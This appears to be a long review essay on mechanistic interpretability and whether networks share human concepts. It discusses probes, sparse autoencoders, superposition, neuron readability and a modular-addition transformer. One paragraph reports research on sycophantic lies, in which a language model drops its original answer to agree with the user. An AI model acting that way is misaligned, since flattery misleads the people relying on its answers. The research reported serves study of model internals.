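Language models learn from human text, so we would expect their activations to contain information about human categories. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human chess concepts in it. They used functions that calculate each concept from the board, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose programmers had coded human ideas about king safety, mobility and threats, and the researchers wrote 116 more. They fitted linear probes to at least 50,000 positions per concept from a database of human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

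"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports results from separate probes for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its training. It compares them with probes trained on the raw board, on the network before training and on random labels. For many concepts, probes on the raw board and the untrained network scored low, so the later high scores reflect something that training added. Scores typically stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they rose with depth and levelled off at around the tenth layer. The score for a threatened checkmate kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that later layers do some looking ahead.

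Some of the mismatches with human concepts followed a pattern. The researchers examined the largest errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. They found 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen in an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate the end of an exchange, while Stockfish's scoring function does not, because the part of the program that searches through moves can do that. If so, the probe had found something closer to "who will be ahead after the exchange" than to Stockfish's score. We would expect this if the network consistently used a slightly different rule, and in this case people can easily understand the difference.

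McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the best-fitting piece values approached those in chess books after 128,000 training steps. This shows only that the concepts correlate with the network's output. The researchers did not erase any concept to see whether the evaluation changed.

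### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used probes to argue that a chess model becomes less human in its deeper layers. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching through moves. They used positions from a published test suite to look for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a pawn protects a knight). They fitted two kinds of linear probe and a small neural network at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18. The best linear probes reached about 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent.

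They also tested whether probes could still detect the concepts in unfamiliar set-ups. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless, but ideas such as outposts still apply. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. For probes trained on ordinary chess with the better linear method, accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6 per cent to 72.4 per cent on these positions. Across all concepts and probes, the falls ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, mostly smaller than the 10 to 20 per cent given in the abstract. The linear probes still scored between 63 and 77 per cent, well above guessing.

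Lomasov and colleagues take the Chess960 results to mean that the model relies on memorised patterns. The model does play this variant far worse than ordinary chess. But the results could also reflect a flaw in the probes, which might have learned details that accompany outposts only in ordinary positions. Probes trained on Chess960 could in principle settle this, and they did no better overall. But they had only 240 positions to learn from, so they might have done badly even if the model represented the concepts clearly.

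The researchers describe the decline in probe accuracy across layers as a drift towards "alien representations". That is possible, but low accuracy for a human concept is not evidence that any particular concept has replaced it. To show a drift, researchers would need to identify the categories that the deeper layers use instead and check that these affect the model's moves. Even then, people might be able to learn those categories.

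Alternatively, the deeper layers may store the same concepts non-linearly. The neural-network probe's accuracy also fell with depth, but this is only weak evidence that the concepts are missing from those layers, because the probe scored lower than the linear probes even where they did well. For knight outposts, it scored 62.3 per cent, compared with 79.6 for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe given by the formula above. The neural network received the activations for every part of the input, including the ones that the linear probes used, and some setting of its weights would reproduce logistic regression exactly. It must therefore have failed to find a good setting, perhaps because it had too few examples.

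The model may also drop the concepts once it has used them. If earlier layers have already taken an outpost into account in judging a move, the last layers, which have to select a move, may need only that judgement. Results from AlphaZero provide some support for this. Probes could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance (which concerns the mix of pieces each side has) from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last shared layer, and the measure contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. An erasure experiment, which Lomasov and colleagues did not try, could test the idea in the transformer. If the model uses outposts and then drops them, erasing the concept in early layers should change its moves, but erasing it in late layers should not.

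Scores in early layers may also be high because those layers are close to the raw description of the board, and a knight outpost is a fact about where pieces stand. Without probes on that description or on an untrained network, we can't tell how much of the 85 per cent comes from the model's training. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem in ELMo. Probes for parts of speech scored slightly higher on its first layer than on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that has memorised their usual tags. Easy access to the board in early layers and the loss of information the model no longer needs would explain the chess results without any alien concepts, though the experiments do not rule such concepts out.

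### Probes on new kinds of case

A probe can also succeed in an early layer by following the wrong rule. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", using a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1. From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that had learned to detect whether the city is in the country, rather than whether the statement is true, would make these errors. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

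Even in later layers, probes trained on simple facts did much worse when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Poulis and colleagues scored probes by the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations contained information about which statements were true, but the first probe's direction did not capture it.

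Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such failures don't show that models have several separate concepts where people have one, because a shared direction may exist even if training on one kind of example doesn't find it. In Llama 3.3, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, including logical truths and facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a general direction does exist. But when the researchers pushed activations along that direction, the model's performance got slightly worse, while pushing along narrower directions made it more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore make little use of the direction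 that best fits the human word "truth".

A direction can also change its apparent meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to science questions. In a conversation where it was "opposite day" and answers should be reversed, the false answers scored as factual. The researchers then trained a probe on data that included opposite-day examples, and it handled them correctly. But when they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, the new direction still worked for general science questions but reversed for questions about what the model experiences.

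Correcting the probe for one kind of context did not make it work in the next. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role the conversation gives it. If so, something like "factual for the character I am playing" might describe the concept better than "factual", and people could still easily understand it.

Probes for concepts other than truth can also fail on new data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for learners' language proficiency lost 37.9 per cent of their performance on unfamiliar collections of text, apparently because they had relied on clues such as topic and language. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that training on varied datasets helps. Transfer to very different material is more convincing than high accuracy on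 one dataset. Garg cites a truth probe that earlier researchers trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations from Spanish. It scored 97 per cent, while a classifier given only the wording scored 49 per cent.

### People supply the labels

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz argues that no set of examples can fully determine which concept a network has learned. Räz discusses an image classifier that learned to recognise airfields and hangars. Other researchers reported that it had also acquired the concept of an airplane, because part of the network responded to the regions of pictures that show airplanes. Räz points out that the network might instead have learned to detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Both descriptions fit the same pictures, so deciding that the network has learned "airplane" takes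 human interpretation. A picture of a shiny tube that isn't an airplane would help distinguish the two, but someone has to think of that alternative before they can test it.

Räz also applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument from a bad lot, which is that choosing the best explanation from a list doesn't help if the right one isn't on it. The method that produced the label "airplane" compared parts of the network with a fixed list of visual categories. A researcher who trains a probe also chooses the list, which often contains only one concept. Räz recommends checking whether methods with different weaknesses agree, and testing them on artificial datasets in which the parts of each object also have labels. These checks would make a label more credible, but people would still have to propose it.

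Research on the board game Othello shows how much depends on that choice. Players place black and white discs, and trapping an opponent's discs flips them to the other colour. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves and used a linear probe to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was right 74 per cent of the time. Garg found that this was worse than the 80 per cent obtainable by noting who placed each disc and ignoring the flips. Other researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe then reached 99 per cent, compared with the 81 per cent obtainable by ignoring the flips. The first probe scored low because the researchers had labelled the squares by colour, while the model represented which player owned each disc, so the low score did not mean that the model represented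 the board in an alien way.

In the Othello case, someone eventually thought of the right labels, but nobody can yet label examples of a machine-only concept. A probe trained on a related human label may still succeed in part. If a researcher trained a probe for volume on the network that prices wood by area, it would do well as long as most piles were the same height, and its errors might look like noise in a concept we share. The researcher couldn't tell from accuracy alone whether the network had a rough version of our concept or an exact version of another one. Looking at the errors might help, because they would mostly involve unusually tall or flat piles.

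Even a complete set of human labels might leave much of a network undescribed. McGrath and colleagues found that most of their probes stopped improving about halfway through AlphaZero's layers, and inferred that their concepts described only the earlier layers. When they automatically split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

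## Do neurons and learned features match the model's own categories?

A researcher who trains a probe chooses a category first and then looks for it in the activations. Researchers can also start with a unit inside the network, most obviously a neuron, and investigate what it responds to. Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to a single thing that people have a word for, but another responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons polysemantic when they respond strongly to several things that people see as unrelated.

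The cat-and-car neuron might represent a single category that covers both, based on a resemblance that people overlook or a rule as odd as quus. Alternatively, the network may have separate categories for cats and cars, much like ours, and use the same neuron in representing both. In that case, the mistake is to expect each neuron to represent just one category.

### Labels from the strongest examples

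Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the label can depend on where the inputs come from. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through the language model BERT and looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the collections suggested three different labels.

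| Collection | What the top sentences for neuron 221 had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and reported an event |
| Novels | Somebody took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random draws. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-sentence sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for directions chosen at random, and 14 per cent of the random draws. Because the rates for neurons and random directions were so similar, the patterns are not good evidence that the neurons represent something. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

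Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along a direction often lie close together, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction represents anything. Some neurons did show steadier trends. Among the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became rarer as the value of neuron 275 rose. Within a single collection, such trends appeared in about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs checked, but only 7.4 per cent of pairs showed a trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages from Wikipedia.

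Neuron 221's value depends on its input in the same way in every collection of sentences, so a label based on one collection is at best a misreading of a broader rule. This fits the account in which the neuron has a consistent category that people misunderstand. But the result for random directions suggests that the neuron may not represent a category at all. People can find a pattern in the top ten sentences for almost any direction, so finding one is poor evidence for either account.

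### Superposition

A network that tracks more categories than it has neurons can't give each one its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores them as overlapping directions instead. For example, a layer of two neurons could store cats as the direction (0.5, 0.87), cars as (0.5, −0.87) and grass as (−1, 0). Each has length 1, and any two are 120 degrees apart. To read a category's score, we project the activations onto its direction.

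| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Grass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Grass | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first neuron has the same value for a cat and for a car, so it looks polysemantic. But when a picture contains only one of the three things, only the correct category has a positive score. The arrangement works less well when things appear together; for example, if a picture contains both a cat and a car, both scores fall to 0.5. Superposition is therefore most useful for sparse categories, meaning ones that are absent from most inputs.

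Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data with sparse features and could fully explain their polysemantic neurons by superposition. This shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains any particular neuron in a large network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that there are other possible causes. For example, two categories might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, so they don't overlap, but the first neuron would still respond to both categories. Networks may also represent categories non-linearly.

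If either superposition or tilted directions explains the cat-and-car neuron, its odd mixture comes from how the network encodes concepts, and the network may still have our concepts of cat and car, or something close to them. A researcher would then need to find the directions the network uses, without knowing in advance what they represent.

### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed finding these directions with a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector h, describes it using a few items from a large dictionary of directions, and then tries to rebuild h from that description:

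z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces z, a list with one number for each feature in the dictionary, and the function σ makes most of these numbers zero and none of them negative. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the numbers in z, plus a fixed vector b_dec. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small:

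loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty. S(z) is often the sum of the numbers in z, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much the penalty counts. A newer type, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

The invented layer shows why the penalty is necessary. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations for a cat, (0.5, 0.87), as 1 × cat or as 2 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × grass, because the three directions add up to zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training on error alone wouldn't favor either. The numbers sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training with the penalty leads to the first.

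Training an SAE requires no human labels. People or language models label the features afterwards, as with the "references to coffee" feature. Many researchers hoped that the dictionary would be a list of the model's own categories. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains only features that don't break down into simpler ones.

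Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when researchers replace one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually did only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The SAEs had failed to reconstruct something the model's predictions depended on, and no feature in their dictionaries accounted for it.

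### Different seeds, different features

An SAE begins training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs find the model's own categories, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features. An algorithm then paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons.

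Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features appeared in no other.

Many of the unshared features had sensible labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. The best match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and concerned short strings of characters inside longer words. The category of country names in these citations is easy to understand, but it is much less clear that it is one of Pythia's own, since the SAE trained with a different seed didn't have it.

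How much the features change between seeds depends on the method. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared more than 90 per cent of their features, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older type was more stable and that larger dictionaries reduced the overlap. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

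In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another SAE. That is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model and dictionary size were different, and they matched features by comparing only the decoders. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

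Deleting the unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, also had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions than deleting stable ones. This was so even though the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often. The labels for unstable features mostly concerned the surface of the text. "Substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones, whereas "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively.

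Although the individual unstable features changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of the space of activations. They may be like the grid lines on a map, which can be drawn at different angles over the same field. If so, GPT-2 does represent something in this region, but there is no fact about which single directions are its categories. A label for one of these features may describe its direction accurately, even though the SAE found that direction only because of its random seed.

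This explanation doesn't apply to the stable features, so they are better candidates for the model's own categories. But all 96 SAEs used the same method, and if that method distorts a category the same way every time, the distorted version will also be stable.

### How the method shapes the features

The size of the dictionary also affects which categories appear in it. Researchers found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. People can understand either version, but it is hard to say whether the model has one category or three.

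Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only make finer divisions or also add something new. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. One comparison used SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The larger one had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had left out something that the larger one captured, since its error was 3.29 where that feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

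The problem with larger dictionaries was instead that many of their features seemed to be compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE, to see whether it could rebuild them from a smaller set of parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the features weren't simply the sum of these parts.

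The sparsity penalty could produce compounds like this even if the model has no such category. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example they credit to Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, as six directions at right angles. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square as 1 × blue + 1 × square, which has a penalty of 2. An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination of colour and shape, so it can describe the blue square with a single active feature, which has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same and the penalty is lower, so training favours "blue square" as a feature. A researcher who found it might conclude that the model has a category for blue squares, when the model only represents the colour and the shape separately.

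The penalty can also leave gaps in a familiar category. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". When "lion" appears, the general feature may stay inactive, although intuitively both should apply. The specific feature can include the information about the first letter, so activating both would only add to the penalty. A researcher who tested the label "starts with L" would find that it failed on "lion" every time. The model would seem to follow a consistent rule different from ours, but the exception would come from the SAE. Before attributing an odd category to a model, we therefore need to check whether it appears with other dictionary sizes and penalties, and whether changing it affects the model's output as the label predicts.

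### Features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned categories ought to fail on it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with SAEs trained on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of similar size. A version of Llama 3.1 wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that had activated the feature.

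In many cases, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. The difference was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. As a control, the researchers also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Labels then scored close to chance, so the test can detect at least some failures.

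Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word, which helps explain the high scores. The label "the word 'lion'" would then be correct, but the category comes from the text and not from anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random copies were usually active on only one word or a few, while features in the trained models covered a wider range of words in deeper layers. A feature that responds to many words with related meanings is better evidence of a learned category than one that responds to a single word, even if both labels score equally well.

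*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely run the same analysis on a randomised network to get a baseline, like the one from the probes on the untrained AlphaZero. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found that parts of its brain seemed to respond, because it tested so many places without correcting for coincidences. In a similar result from the paper, a probe for sentiment did better than chance on 300 sentences from film reviews, even though it was applied to a version of BERT with random weights.

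A baseline doesn't solve the main problem the paper raises, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. The paper recommends that researchers report all of them instead of picking one. For the coloured shapes, this would mean reporting both the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries until an experiment distinguished between them. Researchers could, for example, shift the activations from blue towards red and see whether the model then treats squares, circles and triangles alike.

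People and language models can write convincing labels for features that reflect the text, the SAE or the random seed rather than the model's own categories. A convincing label is therefore not a reason to think that a model shares our categories, though none of this suggests that its categories are strange.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this impression was largely mistaken. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

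Cammarata's first argument concerns InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with later design improvements meant to help deep networks learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions represented broader categories, so a small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated categories together, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing instead.

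Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They had thought that later neurons recovered the car information from this mixture, but he now says that nothing in the network does. Superposition requires this kind of recovery. In the invented layer of two neurons, for example, the scores for cats and cars are useful only if a later part of the network calculates them.

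Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins with one category and grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The letters and the phrase would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. This fits the consistent-but-misunderstood account, because people can follow the neuron's rule once they know how it developed. But we can't predict a neuron's next offshoot from its history.

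In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". They estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and they don't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. In an earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, researchers could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by their most generous measure.

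He warns against taking the figures as precise, because they depend on which weak activations one ignores and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one category or several is partly up to the person counting. People can also be too quick to see a shared category. Someone trying to connect cat faces with car fronts could point out that both have two shiny round things side by side, and the BERT annotators found patterns even in random directions.

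In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. They sorted each neuron's activity into roles, according to which parts of the network drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model using these descriptions was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. Random text contains few near misses, such as "coffin" for "coffee", so this doesn't show the descriptions are exactly right. More impressively, the descriptions helped models write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One for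 Colorado, for instance, has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

These findings conflict less with the experiment on neuron 221 than they seem to. Goodfire studied units inside the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one word or word fragment at a time. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the entries of the vector that BERT's final layer produces. The two kinds of neuron do different jobs, so one may be readable even if the other isn't.

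Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give another reason why neurons can seem harder to interpret than they are. They looked at what MLP neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is involved in two facts with no obvious connection, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", so its effect is easy to understand even though its inputs seem unrelated. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

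### Readable parts and readable behaviour

Even if every neuron has a clear label, a model may use too many neurons for people to understand what it is doing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment. Goodfire had found that keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the neurons it tested raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. The reply applied the same limit on error to 23 models from several companies. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons.

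| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed, smallest model | Neurons needed, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 | 170,000 |

Nobody could read 286,000 labels to find out why a model produced one word. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai notes that the research organisation Transluce had earlier found small, accurate circuits of neurons. The reply also questions Goodfire's 7.8 per cent. That test left one part of the model untouched, and when inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. These measurements don't show what the neurons represent, so the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job still needs an independent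 test, which the group says it is working on.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by testingthewaters (2026), points out that one aim of this work was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Labels based on ordinary text may fail in those situations, as the Quora label for neuron 221 failed on Wikipedia.

### Does one neuron hold one concept?

A neuron can have a clear role without being where the model stores a concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a survey of earlier research, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the model receives examples of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or alter the concept's effect on the model's predictions. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human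 concepts, but finds very little evidence that single units represent them. Units often respond only weakly to the concept, and removing them doesn't have the expected effect.

OpenAI's sentiment neuron easily passes the first test. But Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier did almost as well without the neuron, so the neuron fails the second test and, by Freiesleben's definition, doesn't represent sentiment for that classifier.

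The second condition may be too strict when a network stores the same information in more than one place, as with the two matching neurons that Jiang described. Removing either neuron leaves the information in the other, so each could fail Freiesleben's test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and notes that it can make the results of experiments that remove parts misleading. Researchers can address this by testing groups of units as well as single ones.

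Shone and Dunlap's results suggest how Freiesleben and Goodfire could both be largely right. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron held the fact. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to it. For example, the John neuron has an intelligible role, but the model's knowledge of who wrote the fourth Gospel depends on that neuron and many others.

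Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect the important variables in a model to be neither neurons nor weights. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to postulate before they could detect them. But physicists believe in electrons partly because many different experiments detect them, whereas a large share of SAE features don't reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed.

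### Features as atoms

Lewis Smith, who supplied the example of the coloured shapes, doubts that a model's computation consists entirely of features that people can understand one at a time. A network could store everything it computes as directions, even overlapping ones, without each direction having a meaning that we would recognise. What counts as a simple concept is also unclear. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and "greyhound" seems simple too. If we can't say which is the basic unit for people, we can hardly expect to find out which is basic for a model by using an SAE. For the same reason, whether a neuron represents one concept or two may sometimes have no definite answer.

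In experiments on the grammar of simple sentences, Smith also found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The text that activated them most strongly suggested that they represented something more specific, so a researcher who labelled them from that text would miss their role in the sentences Smith studied. Some knowledge may not correspond to any feature. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because many of its parts work together, without any feature that represents the rule.

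He also imagines a feature that works like the counter in a computer program, recording how many times the program has repeated a step. Programmers understand counters, but only because they know the procedure. The value doesn't describe anything in the input or output, so no collection of examples would make its meaning clear. Some of the 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles that Goodfire couldn't explain might be like this. They would look alien to anyone who studied only the text that activates them, but working out the algorithm would make them seem ordinary.

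## Can we understand categories that no person uses?

Researchers have worked out the whole procedure that some small neural networks follow, and then described what its parts represent. Some of these procedures sort things in ways that no person would.

### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it could answer nearly all the others too.

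The network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. Modulus 7 is small enough to follow by hand. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly round a circle, so that each step is a seventh of a turn. Five steps and then four steps make nine-sevenths of a turn, which ends at the same place as two-sevenths, so 5 + 4 is 2. The network gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the highest:

score(c) = cos(2π(5 + 4 − c)/7)

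The cosine is 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns and smaller otherwise. For c = 2 the angle is exactly one turn, so the score is 1. For c = 3 it is six-sevenths of a turn, and the score is about 0.62.

The network can't put 5 + 4 into this formula, because the sum is what it has to compute. It starts with the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

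With 113 possible answers, one slow wave would hardly separate them, since the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five waves with different frequencies. At frequency 2, for example, every number turns twice as far round the circle. Two waves already help a good deal with modulus 7:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
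| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
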